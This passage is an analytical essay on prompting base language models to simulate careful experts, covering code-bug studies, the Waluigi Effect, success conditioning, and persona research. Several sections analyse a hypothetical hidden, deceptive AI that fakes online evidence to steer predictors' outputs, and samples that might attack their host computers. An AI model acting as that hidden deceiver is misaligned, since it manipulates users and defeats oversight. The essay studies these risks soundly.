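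Real signs of care are rarely independent, because a careless author may have copied a template that contains all twelve. As with Jermyn's 132 theorems, the user must also supply the good work, which limits how much skill a prompt can demonstrate.

The clearest experiment on demonstrated competence is in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Chen and colleagues gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on public code, 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. The examples were either all correct or all slightly wrong, with errors such as a loop that stops one step early.

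Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. An explicit instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little, so the skill shown in the examples mattered much more than the skill requested. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so good work in the prompt could improve what came next. The larger models wrote more correct code overall, as *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out, but buggy examples also reduced their accuracy more, because a better predictor is better at continuing bad code with more bad code.

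Chen and colleagues thought that confusion was unlikely to be a large factor in how Codex responded to the buggy examples, since such bugs are common in public code. Confusion is a more serious alternative explanation for the results of *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), in which models had to finish a program whose existing part contained a potential bug. The share of first attempts that passed the tests fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3.1%, lower than when the models started from scratch. A model that ignored the bug and finished the program in the usual way would also fail like this, so the result is weak evidence about whether models infer a careless author.

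Chess is a cleaner case because skill there has a clear meaning. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model only to predict the next character in records of real games. The model learned to estimate how good the players were, since strong and weak players make different moves. Karvonen found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to skill, and pushing the activity that way raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times. So a predictor can infer skill from the moves alone, and can play below its full ability to match the player it infers. But Karvonen changed the internal activity directly, so the experiment doesn't show that a prompt could do the same. Caution may also be harder to infer from a text than chess skill is from a game, because skill affects nearly every move.

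### Named authors and secure code

Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, came closer to testing caution, in a study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In one task, Copilot had to complete a database function that is easy to write insecurely, so that an attacker can slip in commands of their own. The researchers made small changes to the prompt and counted how many of about 25 suggestions were vulnerable:

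| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Names the lead author of a well-known Python library | 4 of 25 |
| Names Hammond Pearce, the study's own lead author | 11 of 24 |
| Asks for the code "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| Uses tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 |
| Misspells words throughout | 13 of 23 |

The figures for the two named authors are what one would expect if Copilot associated the library author with better code. But asking for secure code seems to have made the suggestions slightly worse, if it had any effect. A difference between 6 and 10 vulnerable suggestions could easily be chance, and all the figures come from a single task. The result for misspellings is the most suggestive, because misspellings show carelessness without any explicit mention of it.

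Other tasks in the study show how specific a demonstration may have to be. Of Copilot's suggestions, 11 of 22 were vulnerable when it had to check whether a user was a moderator, but only 1 of 22 was when the prompt already loaded the database password from a safe place. Pearce and colleagues suggest that good practice tends to appear near other good practice. A simpler explanation is that the prompt had already supplied a password, so Copilot didn't have to write one into the code.

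Of Copilot's 20 suggestions for storing users' passwords, 18 were vulnerable. When the prompt included code that performed one step securely, 17 of 20 were still vulnerable. Importing a library designed for the purpose cut the number to 5 of 21. If Copilot had inferred that the programmer was generally careful, the secure step should have helped too. It seems to have responded more to the available library than to the author's character.

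Copilot in 2021 was far weaker than today's coding models, so these counts are mainly of historical interest. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), which looks at training data rather than prompts, reports that code models reproduce known bugs more often than the fixes, even when their training data contained more of the fixes. It suggests that bugs are natural output for a model because real programmers wrote them. Competent programmers make common slips too, so even a prompt that selects competent people won't remove all of those slips.

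### Whether describing a virtue invites its opposite

Some people think describing a careful character can backfire. In a 2023 forum post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo argues that once a model has been steered toward a trait, its opposite becomes easier to bring out. The effect is named after a video game villain who is a twisted version of the hero Luigi.

Nardo gives three reasons. People mostly write rules in places where people break them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that users there do discuss them. Describing a character takes a lot of information, but reversing one of its traits takes very little more. Stories tend to pair a hero with a villain who has the opposite qualities.

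Nardo also conjectures that a conversation will tend to end up with the opposite of the character the prompt asked for. Because a villain can pretend to be good, good behavior never rules one out, whereas a single openly bad act rules out the hero for the rest of the conversation. On this view, a long enough conversation will eventually produce the villain.

Commenters objected that an ideal Bayesian predictor wouldn't behave this way. Suppose a good character always says A, while a bad one says A or B with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Each A makes the good character more likely. After n of them in a row, the probability of the bad character is

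P(bad) = 1 / (2ⁿ + 1)

which is 1 in 1,025 after ten. The chance of ever seeing a B is only 50%, because that was the chance of a bad character in the first place. A risk at every step doesn't have to add up to certainty if the risk keeps shrinking.

Another commenter replied that a real model can use only a limited amount of earlier text. If that text covers only the last ten answers, P(bad) never falls below 1 in 1,025, and each new answer has about one chance in 2,050 of being a B. If a bad character who has said B keeps saying it, the conversation will eventually get stuck on B. Nardo accepted that the original claim was too strong and that this outcome isn't inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

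How much this matters depends on how well the bad character pretends. With a memory of 100 answers, the bad character in the example becomes improbable enough to ignore. But if it slips only once in 1,000 answers, 100 good ones reduce its probability only from 50% to about 47.5%. And if it behaves perfectly until a particular trigger appears, good behavior before the trigger doesn't make it any less probable.

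Nardo's own evidence was mostly anecdotes about Microsoft's early Bing chatbot turning rude and staying rude, and one commenter suspected that the examples of quick reversals were cherry-picked. The experiments above add a little evidence. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the prompt mostly made the model overdo the described virtue rather than do the opposite. One exception was that the model gave up its position under pressure slightly sooner, after 2.5 turns on average instead of 2.8. When Pearce and colleagues added a comment saying that someone had fixed the kind of security hole they were testing for, vulnerable suggestions rose from 6 to 12 of 25. That fits Nardo's point about rules, since a file with such a comment once had the problem, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

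The commenters are more convincing about where conversations end up. Still, Nardo may be right that describing a character makes its opposite more likely than it was before. If reversing "careful" takes ten extra bits, the careless version is about a thousandth as likely as the careful one. Someone reading a few samples would never notice it. But once a quantilizer was involved, careless authors began to dominate the risk at about that share.

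### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a base model with people known to be careful in situations where their actions have serious consequences. Training text may be a poor guide to such situations, since most of it was written when little was at stake. It also contains people's descriptions of their actions, not the actions themselves. Because people often fail to do what they say they will, Kang and colleagues recommend asking a simulated person what they just did instead of what they would do. This may help, but people also leave out their mistakes when they describe what they did.

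A direct test would start with people whose carefulness is known from their record rather than their writing, such as system administrators who have handled many emergencies well. Researchers would record what each person did in realistic simulated emergencies, then prompt a base model with samples of that person's earlier work and measure how often it took the same actions. For comparison, they would also prompt the model with a short list of the person's traits and, separately, with work by someone who writes just as carefully but has a bad record. If the model acted the same way when given either person's work, the prompt would have selected only a writing style.

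Such a test is feasible for common decisions. About 200 decisions each from the people and the model would usually be enough to distinguish a 90% rate of making backups from an 80% rate. Distinguishing a 1% rate of serious mistakes from a 0.1% rate would take about 1,000 each. Disasters that a careful person causes once in a million actions would be too rare to measure this way, so researchers would have to infer their frequency from smaller mistakes.

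## What a predictor infers from an improbable request

Most of the prompts in those experiments asked for ordinary work, such as a database function or a reply in a chat. An ambitious user wants something rarer, and its rarity is evidence about the author. Few careful experts make a major discovery overnight, but anyone can claim to have made one, so a good predictor may well continue the announcement as if someone had made it up. This is the unlikely-conditional problem. As the text a user conditions on becomes less probable, it becomes more likely that something other than the intended author explains it.

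### The odds that the expert is real

Suppose a user puts a text E in the prompt, hoping that the model will attribute it to a careful expert. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the expert against a rival author are

P(expert | E) / P(rival | E) = (P(expert) × P(E | expert)) / (P(rival) × P(E | rival))

Each of the two products on the right is a joint probability, the chance that this kind of author was at work and produced this text. A rival can be somebody who made the story up, a fraud with forged data, a mediocre researcher who got lucky, a person writing a prompt, or another AI system. The joint probabilities of several rivals add up.

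A routine laboratory report might have a joint probability of 1 in 100 as genuine work and 1 in 10,000 as an invention. The odds that it is genuine are then 100 to 1, or about 99%. A report of an overnight breakthrough might have a joint probability of 1 in a billion as genuine work and 1 in a million as an invention. The odds that it is genuine are then 1 to 1,000, or about 0.1%.

Rarity causes problems when the intended explanation becomes improbable faster than its rivals do. In the example, the genuine report became ten million times rarer, while the invention became only 100 times rarer. Rarity alone is harmless. The exact wording of any full page of text is extremely improbable, yet the minutes of a dull meeting still most likely come from a dull meeting.

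The user can add corroboration, such as a statement from an independent laboratory. If such a statement is 1,000 times more likely when the breakthrough is real, it raises the odds from 1:1,000 to 1:1. But someone who invents a breakthrough can often invent a statement too. If invented breakthroughs come with such statements as often as real ones do, the odds stay at 1:1,000.

The most likely way to satisfy a condition may be one that the user never considered. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* compares this to a time travel story in which someone sets things up so that any note from the future without the right password should lead to a contradiction. The note that arrives says "Do not mess with time", which is just as consistent and much simpler.

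The most likely source of exceptional work also changes over time. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players were most likely exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from an AI. The same shift should happen in other kinds of work as AI systems improve.

### A rival that can fake any evidence

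Corroboration works against a clumsy forger, but Hubinger and colleagues worry more about a powerful AI that already exists unnoticed and can fake whatever reaches the internet. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and colleagues, 2022) suggests why such an AI would stage good research. The AI might expect people in other possible worlds, where it doesn't exist, to ask their predictors for good research. If it makes its own world fit their requests, the predictors will give those people text that it chose.

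Let m be the probability that the model gives to this hidden AI before reading the prompt, and let x be the probability that ordinary events would produce the observation E. If the AI can always produce E, then

P(AI | E) = m / (m + (1 − m)x)

Since x is at most 1, the denominator is at most 1, and the result can't be smaller than m. This is the floor that Hubinger and colleagues describe. No observation can count against a rival that would have produced it too, and any observation that ordinary events might have failed to produce counts in the rival's favor. With m at 1 in 10,000, the numbers are:

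| Chance that ordinary events produce the observation | Probability of the hidden AI |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 99% |

Once a request is less likely than m, the text will more often than not come from the AI. The user can't choose m, which is a property of the model. Hubinger and colleagues think m could be quite high by the time anyone has a powerful enough predictor, if only because the model can't determine what other AI laboratories have built.

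Lucassen and colleagues show that an improbable request can still be a better choice than a real attempt. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of working in the real world, and m, the prior chance that a hostile AI manipulates the text, is also 1%. If the user conditions on the plan having worked, the model predicts a genuine success about half the time, compared with 1% for a real attempt. For plans with little chance of working, conditioning beats a real attempt whenever m is below about one half. The calculation assumes that every genuine success leaves a usable written solution and that every manipulated text is fatal. This argument might persuade somebody who expects a disaster anyway. But the conditioned distribution would be a terrible base distribution for a quantilizer, because half the draws would come from a hostile AI.

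Hubinger and colleagues say the assumption that the AI can fake everything isn't fully true. If the AI produces the right observation only with probability p, its joint probability falls from m to pm, which lowers the floor. A commenter on the post by Lucassen and colleagues therefore suggested choosing at random among ten equally good requests, so that the AI could guess the right one at most a tenth of the time.

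One reply gave an example to test this, with four mutually exclusive events that each have a natural probability of 1 in 8. If the user picks one at random, the AI guesses it 1 time in 4, so seeing that event doubles the odds that the AI is behind it. If the user asks for any one of the four, the natural probability is 1 in 2 and the AI can always produce one, which also doubles the odds, so randomizing gained nothing over a vaguer request. The commenter agreed that users should ask for the least specific thing that serves their purpose, but wanted a more rigorous argument before giving up on randomizing.

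It is also unclear how often a hidden AI would be the best explanation for a strange history. In the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models*, one participant argued that when a future is very unlikely to follow from the present as we know it, more of its probability tends to come from other pasts, and that many of those pasts are dangerous. Jermyn asked why an AI staging strange events should be more likely than humans doing something strange. Nobody in the exchange gave an estimate, and the formula can't provide one.

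Some evidence doesn't depend on who the author is. If a proof passes a trustworthy checker that the user runs, it is valid even if a hostile AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because very few of the outputs people want from a powerful AI can be formally verified. They also expect any checking system to have weaknesses, especially if a person reads the output.

### Shorter spans, chained requests and many samples

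A user can reduce the risk by asking about the near future, before anybody has had time to build a dangerous AI. Suppose a hidden AI exists today with probability 1 in 10,000, and each further year adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody builds one. Suppose also that researchers would find a genuine result of the desired kind within ten years with probability 1 in 10, within three years with probability 1 in 20, and within one year with probability 1 in 1,000. If any such AI would fake the result, the probability that an AI wrote the text is 9% for the ten-year request, 6% for the three-year request and 52% for the one-year request. Shortening the span from ten years to three reduces the risk slightly, but shortening it to one increases the risk sharply because a genuine result becomes so unlikely. A shorter span also does not reduce the chance that a hidden AI already exists.

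Chaining short requests doesn't avoid this. Suppose each year of research has a natural probability of 1 in 100, and m is 1 in 10,000 as in the table. One request carries a 1% risk. If the user then presents the answer as existing research and asks for another year's worth, the two steps together have a natural probability of 1 in 10,000, and the risk rises to 50%. After a third step it is 99%. The true risks would be higher, because research that appears overnight is even less probable. Three requests that don't build on one another would carry a total risk of about 3%.

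Hubinger and colleagues mention one limit to this compounding, which is that at some point the model should correctly conclude that a predictor like itself produced the research. They don't find this reassuring, because the model might still conclude that the most likely predictor of that kind is misaligned.

Risk accumulates even across separate requests. If each sample has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from a deceptive AI, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand samples does. Since the risk per sample can't be lower than m, m also limits the number of samples. With m at 1 in 10,000, even the most modest request allows only about 100 samples before the total risk reaches 1%. This risk is serious for a rough quantilizer because it draws many samples and keeps the best-scoring one, which may well be one written by a capable AI.

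The total is smaller if the samples are correlated, for instance because the model already predicts with confidence whether such AIs exist. Lucassen and colleagues point out that a hidden AI could weaken this correlation. If it leaves no trace online, the model's predictions about it stay uncertain, so some samples will come from worlds with the AI and others from worlds without it.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider taking a majority vote across several similar runs. If each of three independent samples has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, at least two will be bad only about 3 times in a million. But voting works only for short answers, since three careful people asked for a long plan would write three different ones. It also fails if a single bad sample can do damage before the vote, for example by attacking the computers it runs on.

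### When the observation looks like a prompt

Adding evidence that a text is genuine can also make it more likely that someone wrote it as a prompt. Real textbooks seldom open with endorsements, confirmations from proof checkers and reassurances about the date. Suppose a genuine page would include all this 1 time in 100, and a prompt writer would include it 1 time in 2. The additions then multiply the odds of a prompt writer over a genuine author by 50, even though they rule out jokes and frauds. Hubinger and colleagues note that the training data probably contain examples of prompts with their outputs, so the model's predictions should take this explanation into account.

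One proposal is to use a second model to filter out any prompt that it can distinguish from a real document. The filter would have to be at least as good at spotting fakes as the model being prompted. The user could also leave out details that are hard to fake, such as a complete camera image from the future, and let the model fill them in. But the absence of those details might itself be evidence that the text is a prompt.

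A model that recognizes its own earlier output in the prompt may start predicting what it will write next, instead of what a human would write. Whatever it writes is then a correct prediction, so knowing that it was trained on human text no longer helps much in anticipating what it will do. This could happen during ordinary generation, since software adds each token the model produces to the text it reads next.

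Inconsistent details in a prompt can lead a predictor to a different explanation of it. A video with small violations of the laws of physics, for example, may look like a scene from an animated film. An improbable scene might also change how the simulated people in it behave. Hubinger and colleagues imagine using a simulated interview with Bill Gates to run a company. The simulated Gates might work out from the questions what his answers are for and conclude that the interview isn't real. Nobody knows what advice he would then give.

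### Success can select for recklessness

Luck can replace the careful author without any deception. Suppose 90% of people are careful and win big 0.1% of the time, while 10% are reckless and win big 5% of the time. Among the big winners,

P(reckless | big win) = (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.005 / 0.0059 ≈ 85%

A user who prompts a model with the diary of an investor who made a fortune in a year will most often get a gambler's diary. Anyone who then follows the gambler's methods will usually fail.

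Researchers have studied the same effect in decision transformers and similar agents, which learn from records of past behavior and take whatever actions they predict for a requested score. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this goes wrong with a choice among three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. In the training records, an agent chose at random. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, because its losses are so large. Among the records with a reward of exactly 1, two thirds show the safe action and one third shows that gamble. An agent that copies them earns on average

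(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

even though it could have had 1 every time. More data can't fix this, since the agent is copying the successful records accurately and the failed gambles aren't among them. A trained decision transformer averaged −0.02 at best. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, it won 57% of its games, and training on twenty times as much data didn't improve its performance.

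Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a bound that shows why rare scores are the most dangerous to ask for. Let ε be the largest chance that the environment does something unusual at any one step, α the share of the recorded runs that reached the requested score, and H the number of steps. If the target is adjusted for points already earned, the agent falls short of the requested score on average by at most

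ε(1/α + 2)H²

Consider a task with ten steps worth up to 1 point each, where ε is 1 in 1,000. If half the runs reached the requested score, the shortfall is at most 0.4 points. If only 1 run in 100 did, the bound is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because the maximum score is 10.

In another of their examples, the bad choice is a common habit instead of a gamble. Suppose 1% of people take an action that succeeds 99% of the time, and everyone else takes one that succeeds 1% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the successes, so a model conditioned on success still takes the bad action half the time.

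Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that copying successful people never makes success less likely, provided that success is either yes or no and the copy is exact. In the investor example, copying the winners raises the rate of big wins from 0.6% to about 4%. The harm comes from what "a big win" doesn't measure, such as what happens to the other 96%. Russo similarly warns that counting every score above some threshold as a success can make the improvement larger, but that the threshold may not match what the user wants.

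Russo also proves that the relative gain in success from a single choice exactly equals a measure of how far the copy has moved from the original behavior. When two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and people choose them equally often, copying the successes hardly changes how often each is chosen, and the success rate rises only from 50% to 50.005%. A user who gets a large gain this way has therefore moved far from the base distribution and lost much of the reason for trusting the result.

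Repeating the procedure makes the selection stronger. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated success conditioning converges to the policy with the highest stated reward among those that use only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. In the investor example, a second round would raise the reckless share from 85% to 99.6%. The restriction to actions already in use offers little protection with a language model, which gives hardly anything a probability of zero.

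### Asking for good judgment instead of good luck

Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if the outcome carries no information about chance events in the environment. Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the records into groups so that knowing a record's group doesn't help predict those events. It then labels each record with its group's average score, so a lucky gamble gets the same label as an unlucky one, and the user asks for a high average. ESPER always chose the safe action in the three-action example and won 81% of its games of 2048.

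*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that methods that estimate the average value of each action don't have this problem either. The one Paster and colleagues tested also made the safe choice every time, though it won only 70% of its games of 2048.

ESPER needs a reasonable model of the environment's chance events and data that includes failures. Internet text makes the second requirement harder to meet, because people are more likely to write about their successes. But a user can apply the same idea by describing a long record instead of a single success. Suppose 90% of investors are careful, and that careful investors have a 1% chance of going broke each year while reckless ones have a 20% chance. An investor who has lasted twenty years is then 99.8% likely to be careful. Such an investor is less likely to make a spectacular profit, but is the kind of person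 the user wanted.

Qualities that show in the work itself are also safer to ask for. Russo notes that generating text involves no luck from the environment, because each token stays where the model puts it. A proof that passes a checker will pass again, but a profit or a prize depends on outside events that copying the document won't reproduce.

### Predicting the present or the future

The probability of a discovery depends on when it is supposed to happen. A complete solution to AI alignment would be very surprising today but less so in 2050, so a model that predicts the future could give it a much higher natural probability. But by 2050 there may also be powerful AI systems with bad intentions, and Hubinger and colleagues expect that a less improbable request would then be enough to make the model predict one of them.

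Predicting an altered present avoids those later AI systems, but it makes the discovery much harder to explain. If nobody alive today could plausibly do the work, the model may predict that it doesn't get done, or that something very odd is going on. The user might remove from the training data everything that contradicts the imagined present, but the model would then have to learn about that present without also learning to predict the filter.

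Hubinger and colleagues raise a possible reply to these worries in a footnote. A model that reads about an astonishing discovery could infer that unmentioned parts of the world are different too. For example, the field may have started earlier or attracted more talent. Suppose the breakthrough from the opening example has a probability of 1 in a billion in the world as the model knows it. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the field had an unreported five-year head start, which would raise the breakthrough's probability to 1 in 100. The possible head start then adds 1 in 10 million to the breakthrough's overall probability, a hundred times the original figure. If the probability that the breakthrough was made up is 1 in a million, the chance that it is genuine rises from 0.1% to 9%.

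If some mild change to the world would always explain a request, the request justifies only limited suspicion. This argument seems sound, but it doesn't show how common such mild explanations are. In the example, they greatly reduce suspicion, but the breakthrough is still probably invented.

Hubinger and colleagues think developers could probably train a model to predict the future. Tagging documents with their dates might help, as might training on them in chronological order, so that the model always has to predict what comes later. But chronological training would mostly give the model practice at predicting a short way ahead, which might not carry over to 2050.

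Predictions about the future can also change it. If people trade on a model's forecast that share prices will fall, their trades may cause the fall. A model that takes this into account could come to favor forecasts that make themselves true. Asking only about the past should avoid the problem, but even a model trained on old text could infer something about later events from its own existence.

### Measuring the rivals

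The dispute depends on quantities that researchers could partly measure. They could give a pretrained predictor a series of otherwise similar documents, ranging from routine results to wild breakthroughs, each followed by an unfinished line about its origin. They could then read off the probabilities of different endings, such as a named expert, a novelist, a fraud investigation, a prompt collection or an AI. Reading the probabilities directly takes much less computation than sampling, which would need about a million draws to find a one-in-a-million ending. Hubinger and colleagues list several such questions among their open problems, including whether a model given a description of a very advanced technology would attribute it to humans or to AI.

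The competing accounts make different predictions. If a rival can fake everything, the odds in its favor should rise tenfold each time the natural probability of the result falls tenfold. If the model finds milder explanations, the odds should rise more slowly and perhaps level off. If the model ignores improbability, there should be no trend. Researchers would need an independent estimate of how rare each result is. Chess would be a good place to start because the records show how often people of each strength play games of a given quality.

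The placement of the question about authorship could affect the answer. Hubinger and colleagues' sample article on the future of AI ended with a line attributing it to "an AI writer". When they instead put "This article was written by" directly under the title, the model added the name Sophia. They suggest that the model may have detected signs of an AI author in its own text, or that such a line at the end of an article is typical of AI authors. Researchers would therefore have to try several placements and check the results on documents whose authors they know.

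This test would work for rival explanations that leave evidence in the document. It would not reveal the hidden AI, which could have a real person write and sign the text, so the line about the text's origin would name a human. To measure the probability a model gives that explanation, researchers would probably have to examine the model's internal workings.

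## Whether asking for exceptional skill produces experts or fictional ones

A model prompted to write as a careful expert may instead write as a fictional character, which is a much more ordinary possibility than writing as a hidden AI. Training text contains many invented geniuses, and a prompt that praises its author too highly may read like the introduction of one. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo argues that describing a character as skilled improves a model's answers only up to a point, after which more praise makes them worse. If that's right, a user who adds "extremely capable" to a prompt, as Jermyn considered, could get a less capable author.

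### Alice and Jane

Nardo starts with a prompt that contains only a question. A model trained on internet text will often answer it correctly, because correct answers often follow questions in that text. Myths, jokes and common mistakes also follow them, so a good predictor may well answer "red" if a user asks which color angers a bull.

A prompt that introduces a smart, honest character usually gets more correct answers than the question alone. In Nardo's example, the prompt describes such a character, Alice, who never repeats common misconceptions and is sitting in an Oxford library with an encyclopedia at hand. Bob asks her a question, and the model writes her reply.

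Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, prompts a GPT-3.5 model with a story about dropping a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. When the prompt describes Pat as a physicist, Pat predicts that they will fall at the same rate. When it says instead that Pat has never seen the demonstration, Pat expects the ball to land first, and the generated text adds that this is incorrect. The model got the physics right both times, so the description changed only what Pat knew.

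Nardo then introduces Jane, who has an IQ of 9000, a computer of unlimited power, perfect honesty and boundless goodwill. No truthful narrator would write this, so the text is probably fiction. Bad writers say a character is brilliant, perhaps by mentioning a dozen languages or a win at chess, then make the character blunder whenever the plot needs it. Jane is therefore more likely than Alice to invent a gadget in the story, but less likely to give a blueprint that would work.

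The argument implies a curve. Let s be the level of skill that the prompt states and f(s) the probability that the text is fiction. Let R(s) and F(s) be the accuracy of real and fictional people with that description. Then

accuracy(s) = (1 − f(s)) R(s) + f(s) F(s)

Higher praise raises R, but it also raises f, because real people who fit the description become rare faster than invented ones do. Here are some toy numbers, with fictional characters always right half the time:

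| Description | Chance of fiction | Accuracy of real people who fit it | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% | 59.5% |
| "Smart and honest" | 10% | 75% | 72.5% |
| "One of the best in the world" | 30% | 85% | 74.5% |
| "9000 IQ" | 96% | 99% | 52.0% |

With F constant, more praise helps as long as

(1 − f) R′ > f′ (R − F)

where the primes stand for rates of change as s rises. The left side is the accuracy gained among real people, and the right side is the accuracy lost as real people give way to fictional ones. Accuracy peaks when the two are equal.

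In the table, the description that gives the highest accuracy is one for which 30% of the likely authors are fictional. Hubinger and colleagues' search for the best prompt would select it, because the search asks for more skill until measured quality stops improving. That may suit someone who wants one good answer and can check it. For a quantilizer's base distribution, "smart and honest" would be better, since its accuracy is only 2 points lower and it has a third as many fictional authors.

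### Why an assurance doesn't help

A user might try to make the description of Jane credible by opening the prompt with a promise that the story is completely true. Nardo replies that this would work if the model treated the promise as true, but it has no particular reason to. Storytellers make such promises too. If invented stories open this way one time in 1,000 and truthful accounts one time in 10,000, the promise raises the odds that the text is fiction tenfold.

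Nardo borrows the term "outside-text" from the philosopher Jacques Derrida for pages, such as a book's preface or blurb, that seem to stand outside the story and describe it reliably. Derrida denied that any page has this status. In a prompt, the promise and the story are parts of one text, so the model can interpret both as fiction. The date and address tags that Hubinger and colleagues proposed come closer to an outside-text, because developers would keep false tags out of the training data. But the tags would show only where a text came from, so a text with a genuine date could still be fiction.

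### Evidence from future dates

Hubinger and colleagues gave early evidence of how a model responds to implausible framing when they had a GPT-3.5 model judge whether newspaper articles were authentic. A date past 2022 was often enough to change the model's verdict, even on an article with no obvious clues to its real date. When they asked GPT-3.5 for a text from the future, it tended to write like someone living today, using "today" for the actual present.

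The model's erratic judgments make the result hard to interpret. A date should look less plausible the further ahead it is, but the rejections didn't follow that pattern. The model also accepted a report on the Democrats' success in midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when the United States holds no midterms. Hubinger and colleagues report no counts, so readers can't tell how strong the overall pattern was.

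Even a clean result would support only half of Nardo's argument, because the researchers asked an instruction-tuned model for a verdict and didn't measure whether it wrote worse text when given the dates it rejected.

### Praise in prompts to base models

Two early studies put claims of carefulness or skill into prompts for GPT-3 before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. One of its prompts, the "helpful" one, credits the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", as Andreas explains. Another gives examples of answers by a conspiracy theorist. These are the results for the largest GPT-3 model:

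| Prompt | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard question-and-answer format | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The helpful prompt raised the share of true answers by 38 points over the standard format, nearly tripling it. But "I have no comment" counts as true, and about 35 of those points came from answers that were true but uninformative. The share that was both true and informative rose by only 3 points, or about 26 questions, and it was slightly higher with no prompt.

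The standard format was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers had selected 437 of the questions using the model's own answers in that format. On the other 380 questions, the helpful prompt still raised the average truth score from 0.28 to 0.60.

Andreas takes the prompt's effect as evidence that the model infers what the prompt's author believes and wants, but the model may just have followed the prompt's instructions to be truthful. Either way, describing a careful author made this base model more cautious but hardly more knowledgeable, and a quantilizer's base distribution needs to be both.

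Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested stated skill more directly by having GPT-3 translate French into English. One prompt just labeled the two languages, and another said that "the masterful French translator flawlessly translates" the phrase. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. On a smaller model, the masterful translator prompt scored 26.5 and the plain labels scored 23.5. On a larger model, the scores were 32.9 and 33.3. Both differences are small, and the prompts differ in more than praise. "Masterful" is also ordinary praise for a translator, so the comparison doesn't test extreme claims such as an IQ of 9000.

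Reynolds and McDonell share Nardo's worry about genre. They warn that if a user tells the model to be thorough and point out mistakes, it may write a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong and the other speaker grows increasingly exasperated. They prefer to set up a conversation between a teacher and a student, where readers expect those qualities without being told. This advice fits Nardo's argument, since a familiar situation can imply competence without the boasting that suggests fiction. However, Reynolds and McDonell report no measurements to support the advice.

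### Expert labels and factual questions

Most later studies give an instruction-tuned model a short label such as "You are an expert in biology". Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on nine models from four families, using 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. No role did significantly better than no role at all, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than other roles.

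Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise significantly if someone could pick the best role for each question. But their methods for predicting that role often did no better than choosing at random, so the potential gain is weak evidence that each question has a right expert. With 162 roles, at least one would almost always answer correctly even if every role made the model guess.

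Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer loss of accuracy. MMLU scores fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. But a long "Safety Monitor" persona raised the rate at which a model refused jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9%.

Hu and colleagues explain the contrast by when a model learns each skill. In their view, a model learns facts in pretraining, and extra instructions interfere with recalling them, whereas it learns tone, format and refusals in later training, and a persona strengthens these. Their results on open-ended questions, which a model graded out of 10, only partly fit this explanation. Scores rose by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and fell by 0.65 for coding. But reasoning scores also rose, by 0.40, even though they list reasoning without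 examples among the skills learned in pretraining. They attribute that gain to better formatting, which may be correct, but they could have explained a loss just as easily.

They also tested models trained on long written chains of reasoning. In these models, every persona raised the scores for reasoning, coding and science, and the matching expert did no better than a random one. The extra text seems to have helped more than the expertise it described.

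### Degrees of expertise

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to tracing Nardo's curve, because it varied the level of expertise. It tested nine instruction-tuned models on 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the expert label helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. When asked to act as a very narrow expert, one Gemma model did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

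Accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points with each step up in the persona's education, on a scale from "uneducated" to "graduate-level", though the graduate-level persona scored lower than expected for its level. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points with each step in specialization, for example from an expert in math to one in abstract algebra to one in groups and rings.

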